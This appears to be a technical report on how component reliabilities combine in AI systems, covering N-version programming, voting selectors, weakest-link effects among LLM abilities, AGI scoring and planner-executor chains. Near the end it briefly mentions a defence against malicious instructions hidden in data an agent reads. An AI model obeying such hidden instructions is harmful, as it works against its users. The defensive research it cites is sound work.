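In very reliable systems, even a rare shared cause of failure can produce more system failures than all other causes combined. In a worked example from Auburn University, a system works if at least three of its seven parts work, and each part has a reliability of 0.975. If the parts fail independently, the system fails about once in five million uses. If 1 percent of each part's failures came from a shared cause that disabled all seven at once, the system would fail about once in 4,000 uses.

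Common causes of failure also undermine the importance measure. Rausand warns that the derivative cannot be used as defined when parts are dependent, because the system's reliability then depends on more than the reliabilities of its parts. An AI developer therefore cannot predict how two components will perform together from their separate scores alone, and also needs to know how often they fail on the same inputs.

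### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Hardware engineers can often reasonably assume that parts fail independently, since a worn bearing in one pump does not affect the bearing in another. Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which reports a NASA experiment led by David Eckhardt, cautions that redundancy does not necessarily work as well for programs as it does for hardware. Copying a program also copies its faults, as Avizienis (1990) points out in *Software Fault Tolerance*. Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had therefore been developing N-version programming since 1975. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output on which most of them agree.

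In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests and compared 241 output values per test with those of a reference program.

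Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, where independent failures would have produced about 126 (a figure that follows from the test statistic Knight and Leveson report). On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and shared faults occurred across both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Two programs missed a case when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, which made one fail 231 times and the other 37 times. The first failed every time the second did, so it would have been useless as a backup against this fault.

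Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17. On average, a single program failed on 0.0007 of the tests and a group of three on 0.00004, according to Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. If the same programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed on about one test in a million on average, a reduction by a factor of more than 600.

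The reply was to Avizienis and three former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They had argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom process and not N-version programming, which by then included strict rules for isolating the teams and recording all communication. They also pointed to a UCLA study with six versions, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided, and that different faults can make programs fail on the same input. They added that the study's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions could hardly differ.

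The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. Eckhardt's group, which included Kelly, used programs from a process close to the UCLA one and also had to reject the assumption of independence. Neither side had run the controlled comparison that would settle whether a stricter process reduces the number of shared failures. Knight and Leveson claimed only that calculations which assume independence overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify the assumption at the failure rates that life-critical systems require, which for airliners means about one failure in a billion hours.

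Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. The agents used 23 AI models and three programming languages to produce 48 programs that passed the entry tests. Over a million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

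Majority votes among three of these programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so the benefit for a typical program was modest. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared an error, and the beta-factor method predicts such a floor. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that voting among programs written by language models delivers less than half the gain it would if the programs failed independently.

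### The selector as a part in series

A parallel block diagram also assumes that the system will use a correct output if any part produces one. This holds for two pumps that feed the same pipe, because water flows if either one works. But when two programs give different answers, something has to choose between them. Avizienis notes that a system with only two versions can detect a disagreement but cannot settle it.

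Sometimes it is enough to detect that two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two programs control the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differ by too much for too long, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly and land safely without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. The same design can work for an AI agent that can stop and ask a person, but not for a research assistant that has to answer.

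A system that must choose among outputs needs a selector, and Avizienis describes two main types. One is a vote, which goes wrong when a majority share an error. The other is an acceptance test, a check written for the task, which goes wrong when it lets an error through. A vote also requires a rule for when two outputs count as the same, which is easy to write for numbers but hard for essays or research reports.

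The selector's effect is easy to calculate for the version of the research assistant in which either component can answer alone. With independent failures, both components are right on 54 percent of questions, exactly one is right on 42 percent, and neither is right on 4 percent. If the selector picks the right answer in a share $w$ of the cases where only one component has it, then

$$C = 0.54 + 0.42\,w.$$

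| Selector | $w$ | Whole | Same result as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the wrong answer | 0 | 0.54 | Product (O-ring rule) |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average |
| Always trusts the analysis model | 0.86 | 0.90 | Best member |
| Always picks the right answer | 1 | 0.96 | Either one suffices |

The same two components can therefore follow four different composition rules, depending only on the selector. If the selector is right in fewer than 86 percent of these cases, the assistant does worse than it would with the analysis model alone.

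The selector is in series with the redundant group. Let $v$ be the probability that it picks a right answer when at least one is available. Then $C = v \times 0.96$ for two components. As the developer adds more components with independent failures, the group's reliability approaches 1, so $C$ approaches $v$. The selector's Birnbaum importance is 0.96, compared with at most 0.4 for either component. However, $v$ may not stay constant, since a larger group also produces more wrong answers that the selector could pick.

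A small planning experiment from 2023 shows how much this part can matter. It is the running example in Samani and Atkeson (2026), *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how classical engineering methods apply to language models. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote 100 plans for rearranging toy blocks, and 40 were valid. When a conventional program checked each plan against the rules and returned the errors for revision, 88 were valid after revision. With the same planner but GPT-4 as the checker, 55 were valid after revision, and GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans.

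### Which classical methods carry over

Exact checkers like the one for block plans exist for only some tasks. Without one, a system has to use a language model's past record to decide how far to rely on it, and Samani and Atkeson find that engineers already have methods for most of these decisions. A system can send each type of problem to the component that has handled it best, or weight each component's vote by its past errors. It can also check an output only when the expected harm from acting on it unchecked outweighs the effort of checking. All of these methods need an alternative to the model when it does badly, so they work only in systems that already have some redundancy.

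The evidence that they help is still thin but encouraging. BORA searches for good experimental settings with a statistical optimiser and queries a language model for suggestions only when the search stalls. It queries the model sooner if earlier suggestions were useful. Its best values were up to 67 percent higher than those of an optimiser that relied on the language model alone. Another optimiser, CALIPER, tests the language model's advice against measurements before using it. It matched a system that always followed the advice when the advice was good, and outperformed it when the advice was bad.

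Several assumptions behind the classical methods fail for language models, however. A pump's failure rate changes slowly, but a language model's can change overnight when its developer updates it, so old records may mislead. Samani and Atkeson suggest giving recent results more weight. A system also gets outcome data only for answers it uses or checks. If it stops checking a model with a good record, it will not detect when the model gets worse, so it should keep checking a random sample of the model's answers. Standard methods for combining measurements, such as the Kalman filter, assume that errors follow a bell curve, but a language model's answers may usually be close and occasionally be wildly wrong.

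Shared errors are harder to deal with, because models that agree look reliable whether or not they are right. In one study of molecule design, every language model tested underestimated the same property, so no way of weighting the models could correct the result. Samani and Atkeson recommend that developers compare all the models with a trusted reference on the same inputs before treating agreement as evidence. This comparison provides the information on joint failures that the series and parallel formulas leave out.

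## Is a single model held back by its weakest ability?

A language model's abilities, such as coding, reasoning and reading Spanish, are not separate components, but many tasks need two of them at once, so the same composition rules can apply to their scores. If a model's score on a task equals its score on the weakest ability the task needs, a developer should train that ability first, and a forecaster can ignore the strongest.

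*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is held back by its weakest ability, using 17 models from 2024. Its benchmark, CrossEval, covers seven abilities (English, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use, long context and Spanish) and seven pairs of them, such as tool use with coding. There are 100 prompts for each ability and each pair, 1,400 in all, and 60 percent of them are hard.

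Most of the prompts have no single right answer, so two experts rated three sample answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings. The researchers then had GPT-4o grade new answers, using the rated samples as a guide. Its grades had a correlation of 0.70 with the experts' ratings. The experts gave the same rating 55 percent of the time. The published scores are average grades rescaled to run from 1 to 100, so a 3 out of 5 becomes 50.5.

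In 58 cases, a model's scores on two abilities differed by more than three points. The combined score was below both in 38 of these cases, and between them but closer to the lower one in the other 20. (A recount from the published scores gives 37 and 21.) Zhong and colleagues call this pattern the "Law of the Weakest Link".

A strict weakest-link rule predicts a combined score equal to the weaker ability, however, not below it. Sorting the 58 cases by pair shows where the low scores come from:

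| Pair | Cases | Below both | Average distance from the weaker ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition and reasoning | 8 | 7 | −6.9 |
| Long context and coding | 11 | 11 | −6.2 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 13 | 8 | −1.0 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 12 | 7 | −0.6 |
| Coding and reasoning | 8 | 4 | −0.3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 3 | 0 | +2.7 |
| Tool use and coding | 3 | 0 | +4.1 |

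The result depends heavily on the pair of abilities, which suggests that some sets of prompts are harder than others. All 17 models scored lower on long context with coding than on either ability alone, including the six whose two abilities were about equal. The combined prompts cover whole code repositories, long logs and software manuals. Zhong and colleagues used the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts throughout, but they defined the levels separately for each ability, so a hard coding prompt is not necessarily as hard as a hard repository prompt. They acknowledge that making scores comparable across abilities needs more research.

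The two Spanish pairs avoid this problem because their prompts are translations of the English reasoning and image prompts. The weakest-link prediction does well on these pairs. On the translated reasoning prompts, 12 of the 17 models scored within 2.2 points of their English reasoning score. But this is partly because of how the tests were built. In all 25 Spanish cases, the combined test is a translation of the weaker ability's test, so a model that reads Spanish well should get about the same score on both.

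### What the rules predict for tool use

Tool use is the ability closest to the subject of composite systems. Only Meta's three Llama 3.1 models have scores for tool use alone and for both of its pairs:

| Llama 3.1 size | Second ability | Tool use (the minimum) | Second ability alone | Average | Product | Actual combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Coding | 42.1 | 55.1 | 48.6 | 23.2 | 46.9 |
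| 8B | Reasoning | 42.1 | 54.0 | 48.0 | 22.7 | 43.8 |
| 70B | Coding | 47.0 | 65.5 | 56.3 | 30.8 | 50.3 |
| 70B | Reasoning | 47.0 | 62.9 | 55.0 | 29.6 | 49.5 |
| 405B | Coding | 47.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 33.1 | 52.2 |
| 405B | Reasoning | 47.9 | 69.3 | 58.6 | 33.2 | 51.7 |

All six combined scores are slightly above the minimum and below the average. One of Hirshleifer's rules between the minimum and the sum weights the weaker score 0.8 and the stronger 0.2. It comes within 0.8 points of five of the combined scores and within 2.3 points of the sixth. Those weights fit well only because they were easy to pick after seeing the results, but they give an idea of how much the stronger ability seems to help.

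The product of the scores is at least 18 points too low everywhere, but this is not evidence against the O-ring rule. Multiplication makes sense for success rates, or for shares of an item's value, as in Kremer's definition of quality. A score of 50 on CrossEval means the average answer was "okay", not that half the answers were right or that an answer kept half its value. The scale also has no natural zero. If a more lenient judge added ten points to every score, the minimum and the average would rise by ten, but the product for the 405B model with coding would rise by nearly 13. A proper test of the product would need the share of answers that meet a fixed standard for each ability and each pair.

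Even the small advantage over the minimum may have another cause. The prompts for tool use alone mostly ask about uploaded files or about recent or local facts, which require web browsing, while the paired prompts mostly require running code. A Llama model that runs code better than it browses would therefore score higher on the paired prompts than on tool use alone, even without help from its stronger ability. Some of the advantage may also be noise. If grades for single answers typically vary by one point out of five, a score from 100 prompts has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and most of the six differences are not much larger than that.

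Zhong and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. The six tool-use results were again above the minimum, but the overall pattern was weaker. Of 48 cases with a clear gap, 24 fell below both abilities, 18 were nearer the weaker one and 6 were nearer the stronger one. The combined scores still cluster around the weaker ability, but how often they fall below it depends on the judge.

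### Changing one ability at a time

Comparing models cannot show what would happen if one ability improved. Zhong and colleagues therefore tried to change single abilities with written advice. GPT-4o went through a model's answers and grades for one ability and drew up a list of principles, which the researchers then gave the model as standing instructions. They did this for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For both models, image recognition was weaker than reasoning. The changes in points were:

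| Model | Advice on | Reasoning | Image recognition | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Reasoning | +2.85 | −0.99 | −3.46 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Images | −1.36 | +3.71 | +4.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Reasoning | +3.46 | +5.69 | +2.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Images | −3.34 | +6.19 | −0.13 |

The Claude results favour the weakest-link rule. With the advice on reasoning, reasoning gained more than image recognition lost, so the average and the product both predict a small rise in the combined score. The combined score fell instead, as the minimum predicts, but by more than three times as much as image recognition did.

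The Gemini results are less clear. Advice on images raised the weaker ability by 6.19 points, the largest gain in the table, but the combined score did not change. Reasoning fell at the same time and became the weaker ability, yet the lower of the two scores was still 3.1 points higher than before.

In ten cases across both models and three pairs of abilities, one ability rose while the other fell. The combined score moved in the same direction as the weaker ability in nine of them. The weaker ability was image recognition in all ten, so the experiment cannot show whether this is a general rule about weak abilities or specific to how these two models handle images. The advice also changed several abilities at once, and GPT-4o derived it from CrossEval's own prompts, so some of the gains may not carry over to new questions.

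### Compensatory and non-compensatory tests

Psychologists who design exams have argued about the same choice since around 1980. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, use the example of solving x/5 + 3/10 = 2x, which takes skill with both fractions and equations. IRT stands for item response theory, which estimates people's skills and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be a student's two skills, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability. A compensatory formula adds the skills before converting them:

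$$P = \sigma(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d).$$

A non-compensatory formula gives each skill its own chance of success and multiplies:

$$P = \sigma\big(a_1(\theta_1 - b_1)\big) \times \sigma\big(a_2(\theta_2 - b_2)\big).$$

Here $d$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are difficulties, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ measure how strongly the question depends on each skill. The second, non-compensatory formula is the O-ring rule applied to a single question. For a student with skills of 2 and −2, with every difficulty set to 0 and every $a$ set to 1, the compensatory formula gives a 50 percent chance of success, and the non-compensatory formula gives 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10 percent. Under the non-compensatory formula, improving the first skill can never raise this student's chance above 12 percent.

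The compensatory and non-compensatory formulas are hard to tell apart in practice. Tamano and colleagues cite earlier work in which both fitted data from a non-compensatory process about equally well on average, especially when the skills were correlated. They differ for people who are strong in one skill and weak in the other, because the compensatory formula badly underestimates their stronger skill.

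The same difficulty affects language models, because a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 early models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. The scores suggested three abilities (comprehension, reasoning and predicting text) rather than one, but these were also positively correlated. Researchers can therefore tell which formula is right only by testing models with uneven abilities.

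Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted both formulas to language models' answers to 1,040 planning questions. Among the simple options, the non-compensatory formula with two abilities predicted held-out answers best, getting 86.1 percent right. A single ability and the compensatory formula with two abilities each got 84.7 percent. The non-compensatory formula with two abilities also scored best on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters.

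This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because Huang and colleagues gave both abilities the same weight in the compensatory formula. The formula then depends only on their sum, which is a single number per model, so it could hardly do better than a formula with one ability. The result is good evidence that planning involves at least two abilities. To show that they do not compensate for each other, the non-compensatory formula would have to beat a compensatory one in which the weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ vary from question to question.

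Their experiments give more direct evidence. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, judging which actions are possible now and what they would change, but barely improved the second, working out which situations can be reached at all. Accuracy stayed around 3 percent on one kind of question that depends heavily on the second ability. For a related kind of question, Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of what could be reached, and its accuracy rose from 56.9 to 70.0 percent. They estimate that the list improved the second ability and left the first unchanged, which makes it a cleaner intervention than the advice in CrossEval. They tested only open-weight models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so stronger models may not have the same weakness.

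### When the combination itself is the problem

All these rules assume that an ability stays the same when a task also requires another one. Two experiments from late 2026 cast doubt on this assumption.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) tested models on prompts that combined several unrelated tasks, each of which the model had solved alone in three out of three attempts. With ten difficult science questions per prompt, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. The models wrote less reasoning per task as the number of tasks grew, and a task in a prompt of ten typically got about 29 percent of the reasoning it got alone. Reasoning shrank by a similar share for all tasks, so those that needed long reasoning failed first. A model may therefore score lower on a prompt that needs two abilities than it does on either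 ability alone because it spends too little effort on each part, not because either ability is weak.

The size of the effect varies a lot between models. When Li and colleagues asked models the whole set of science questions, six at a time, accuracy fell by an average of 10.5 points across eight models but by only 0.9 points for Claude Opus 5.

The second experiment, in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), tests the product directly. The researchers used soft prompts, short blocks of learned numbers placed before the input, to teach small language models separate skills. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps the digits in each neighbouring pair, so that 66473782 becomes 66747328. Other skills edit a name or a total in a record.

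For record editing, the researchers kept only pairs in which the model performed each skill correctly at least 90 percent of the time, so the minimum of the two accuracies predicts at least 90 percent for the pair, and their product predicts at least 81 percent. When the model had to apply both skills in one call, average accuracy was between 1.1 and 7.6 percent. When it wrote down the first result and applied the second skill in a new call, accuracy was at least 99 percent. The low accuracy in a single call therefore came from interference between the skills rather than weakness in either one.

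A skill's score also did not predict whether it would work with a partner. The researchers trained some digit skills next to a fixed partner, and these pairs reached median accuracies of 98.0 and 95.3 percent on two models. When they replaced the partner with another block that performed the same operation at least 90 percent of the time on its own, accuracy dropped to 12.7 and 0.5 percent.

These are artificial skills in models with at most 7 billion parameters. Ordinary instructions seem to interfere less. When the researchers described the record edits in words, the largest model did about as well in one call as in two on 16 of 18 pairs that changed different parts of a record. Still, no formula based only on the two separate scores could have predicted the failures.

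### Should an overall score be an average?

The choice between adding and multiplying also matters for attempts to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, and give each a weight of 10 percent. GPT-4 gets 27 percent and GPT-5 gets 57 percent. (Fourati's version of the table gives 58.)

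The average is hard to reconcile with how they describe intelligence. They compare a mind to an engine that is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components", and they warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights on similar grounds and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent.

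Fourati proposes a different total, which averages the generalised mean $M_p$ over all exponents from 1 down to −1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp.$$

GPT-4 then gets 7 percent and GPT-5 gets 24 percent. The amnesiac system that worries Hendrycks and colleagues, assumed perfect at everything else, would drop from 90 percent to about 38 percent. This total is also much less sensitive to the treatment of zeros than the geometric mean. GPT-5's score would fall only from 24 to about 22 percent if its zero for storing memories counted as a true zero.

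Fourati supports the new total by noting that it is closer to scores on other hard tests than the average is. For example, GPT-5 got between 10 and 18 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. But a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, so the match may be a coincidence.

The more serious problem is that a low score can result from a hard test as well as from a weak ability. Fourati also applies the method to 17 published benchmarks, where GPT-5.1 scored 94 percent on one mathematics competition and 1 percent on a much harder one. The harmonic mean of its 17 scores is about 11 percent, but it rises to about 28 percent if the harder competition is left out. The harder competition therefore more than halves the mean, even though the score on it is little evidence of whether the model is weak at mathematics.

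The result also depends on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 scores 60 percent for hearing because it recognises speech well. But it scores zero for rhythm and musical judgment, so a geometric mean of the parts of hearing is close to zero. Taking the minimum had the same problem in Kremer's waiter example.

Whether to average the ten ability scores depends on what the total is meant to predict. If each task needs one of the ten abilities, and all ten come up equally often, the average is the expected result on a randomly chosen task. If every task needs all ten, the total should be much closer to the product or the minimum. Real work falls between these cases. For example, many office tasks require remembering what happened the week before, but few require musical judgment.

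Strong abilities can also make up for weak ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe developers who use long prompts in place of long-term memory and web search in place of reliable recall. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and regard them as expensive and brittle, since a long prompt cannot hold weeks of experience. Still, the workarounds are one reason GPT-5 is useful for many tasks even though the lowest of its ten scores is zero.

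## When one model works from another's output, which of the two sets the limit?

In many composite systems, one model works from another's output instead of the original material. For example, a summariser condenses a long file for a reader model, or a planner writes instructions for an executor that calls the tools. The first model limits the second only if the second has no other source of information. The second often does have one, and experiments have given conflicting results about which model needs to be stronger.

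### What a later model cannot recover

Suppose a small model summarises a patient's file and a larger model answers a doctor's questions from the summary. If the summary leaves out an allergy, the larger model cannot find it. Information theorists express this as the data-processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ the full material, and $M$ a message that a model produces from $C$ alone. Then

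$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting the material can keep what it reveals about the answer or lose some of it, but cannot add to it.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to teams of agents and derive that an ideal reader's error rate is never lower with the message than with the full material. The proof is that anyone who has the full material can write the same message and then answer from it.

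An accurate message can still be useless. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. If each agent reports only the probability that the two match, both correctly report 50 percent, which doesn't show whether the right connector arrived. Chu and Shen ran 60 cases of a richer version that included capacities and temperatures as well as connectors. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the specifications gave all 60. Two of the three models had calculated their own probabilities exactly, so better agents would not have helped.

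For a chain in which one model writes a message $M$ and another writes an answer $A$ from it, the inequality gives

$$I(C;A) \le \min\{\,I(C;M),\; I(M;A)\,\}.$$

The weaker model sets a ceiling on the chain's accuracy, but the result can fall below it. Suppose the first model passes on a yes-or-no fact correctly 90 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, with independent errors. The final answer is right in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of cases, where the second term counts the cases in which both models err and the errors cancel. If we measure a success rate $p$ by its advantage over a coin toss, $2p - 1$, the two models' advantages multiply to give 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which corresponds to 74 percent. The chain therefore follows the O-ring rule after we correct for guessing.

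### Ways around the ceiling

The inequality holds only if the second model gets all its information about the case from the message, so it no longer applies when that model can also read the original material. In the planted-fault experiment by Bu and colleagues, for example, most models recovered far more of their accuracy when later stages could read the original problem.

Being able to ask questions also helps. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and told another agent which entry mattered. If the table has 64 entries, an agent that must send it without knowing the question needs about 64 bits. If the other agent first names the entry, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. When the agents could send at most 64 tokens (word fragments), two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly if the question came first, and 74 if the table holder had to send whatever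 fitted.

That advantage disappeared when a program encoded the table compactly enough to fit within the token limit. With 1,024 entries, the complete coded table fitted into 256 tokens, but the larger Qwen model answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly. It answered all 25 after Chu and Shen gave it eight times as much room to reason, so the limit had moved from the message to the model reading it. A third model, Gemma, could ask a question but left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did slightly worse than with a fixed message.

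A poor message does little harm if the model receiving it can answer from its training and doesn't use the message, but models do sometimes use it. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model search and other tools for a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 44.9 to 39.9 percent, partly because search results replaced facts it had recalled correctly.

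### Summarisers and readers

He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, measured how much each model matters when a smaller one summarises for a larger one. The summariser received a document and a question, and the reader answered from the summary. The summarisers came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and the readers ranged from 1 to 405 billion parameters and included GPT-4o. Three of the five datasets test question answering on invented patient records (LongHealth), company filings (FinanceBench) and research papers (QASPER). The other two contain chatbot conversations and web pages.

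On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen summariser of about 1 billion parameters with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60 percent. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with one of 405 billion raised accuracy by at most 12 percent on LongHealth and at most 1 percent on FinanceBench. The larger summariser used only 1.3 percent more computation per summary, because its summaries were less than a quarter as long.

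The experiment shows that a very large reader cannot make up for a poor summary. About 36 percent of the summarisers' errors put a wrong answer into the summary, 33 percent left the answer out, and 30 percent omitted details that the answer needed. These figures do not show that summarising is always the more important job, because the comparison covers small summarisers and large readers, and accuracy hardly rose once the reader reached somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. A developer with a 1-billion-parameter reader might get more from upgrading the reader.

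He and colleagues also estimated mutual information directly, to judge a summariser without running the whole system. For a summary $z$ of document $x$, in a set of $N$ documents, they average the quantity

$$\ln p(z \mid x) - \ln\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N} p(z \mid x_l)\right).$$

The estimate measures how much more probable the summary is given its own document than given a randomly chosen one. A summary general enough to suit any document scores zero. Larger summarisers scored higher, and on web pages the estimate had a correlation of −0.84 with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. However, the estimate counts information about the document, not about the answer, so a summary full of irrelevant details can also score well.

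Some systems with a summariser of 7 or 8 billion parameters beat GPT-4o working alone by 4 points on LongHealth. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the inequality concerns an ideal reader and real models make poor use of long texts. Suppose GPT-4o finds the answer in a full record 70 percent of the time. If a summary keeps the answer 80 percent of the time and GPT-4o then finds it 95 percent of the time, the pair reaches 76 percent. In Tran and Kiela's notation, $Y$ is the answer, $C$ is the full material, $M$ is the summary, and $\tilde{C}$ is the part of the material that a model effectively uses. Both $I(Y;\tilde{C})$ and $I(Y;M)$ are at most $I(Y;C)$, but either can be larger than the other.

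A second model also adds computation. *PACE* (2026) notes that the argument for a single agent assumes a fixed total of reasoning tokens and a model that does not get worse with longer texts. It also notes that teams can get around the bound when a task needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a chain of agents at equal reasoning budgets, on questions that require several facts. With 500 reasoning tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent and the chain 37.6 percent across four models and two datasets. The chain did better for some combinations of model and dataset, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on one dataset, where it scored 66.0 percent against the single agent's 60.0. But Gemini's budget setting did not control its reasoning precisely, and chains produced more visible reasoning than single agents under the same setting.

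### A two-by-two test of the composition rule

Knowing which upgrade helps more does not tell us how the two parts combine. For that, a researcher needs a weak and a strong version of each part and the scores of all four pairings. Let $C_{ww}$ be the score with both parts weak, $C_{ss}$ with both strong, and $C_{sw}$ and $C_{ws}$ with only the first or only the second strong. Then calculate

$$T = \ln \frac{C_{ss}\,C_{ww}}{C_{sw}\,C_{ws}}.$$

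Under the O-ring rule, upgrading one part multiplies the score by the same factor whatever the quality of the other part, so $T$ is zero. If an upgrade helps by a larger factor next to a strong partner, $T$ is positive, which points towards the weakest-link rule. If it helps by a smaller factor, $T$ is negative, which points towards substitution. For the CES family, $T$ is positive when the elasticity of substitution is below one and negative when it is above one. With versions of quality 0.6 and 0.9, the rules give:

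| Composition rule | Both weak | One strong | Both strong | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (weakest-link rule) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 |
| Product (O-ring rule) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| Either one suffices | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Best member | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.41 |

Score ceilings lower $T$. Suppose the weak pair scores 50 percent and either upgrade alone raises the score to 75 percent. Under the O-ring rule, the strong pair would score 112.5 percent, which is impossible. Even a perfect score gives $T$ = −0.12, which looks like substitution. The tasks should therefore be hard enough to keep the best pair well below 100 percent.

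A $T$ of zero can also be misleading. If the summariser has a quality of 0.5 or 0.6 and the reader 0.90 or 0.95, the minimum is always the summariser's quality, so $T$ is zero under the weakest-link rule as well as under the product rule. The test can distinguish the two rules only if each part is the weaker in some pairings.

### Planners and executors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for systems with a planner and an executor, tested 23 pairs of models on 84 tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The planner breaks the request into steps, the executor calls the tools, and the planner can revise its plan after seeing the result. PEAR also measures resistance to attacks, but the scores here are for ordinary task success, averaged over five runs.

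*IPIGUARD* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 97 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that also supplies PEAR's tasks. Its planner fixes the list of tool calls in advance to protect the agent against malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Its executor fills in missing details and may add calls that only read data. Żywot and colleagues tested an orchestrator on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for assistants with tools. The orchestrator plans, delegates to sub-agents and writes the final answer. In their row of the table below, both planners are the same 8-billion-parameter orchestrator, but the "strong" one has step-by-step reasoning switched on. The sub-agents have 1.7 or 32 billion parameters.

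| Source | Weak and strong version | Both weak | Only planner strong | Only executor strong | Both strong | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash | 29.6 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 64.4 | +0.32 |
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini | 57.7 | 71.8 | 48.7 | 70.2 | +0.15 |
| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek V3, R1 | 76.2 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 79.0 | +0.03 |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o | 35.1 | 51.6 | 58.8 | 75.3 | −0.14 |
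| An and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | 69.1 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 75.3 | +0.12 |
| Żywot and colleagues | Reasoning off, on; sub-agents 1.7B, 32B | 7.9 | 23.0 | 13.3 | 23.6 | −0.50 |

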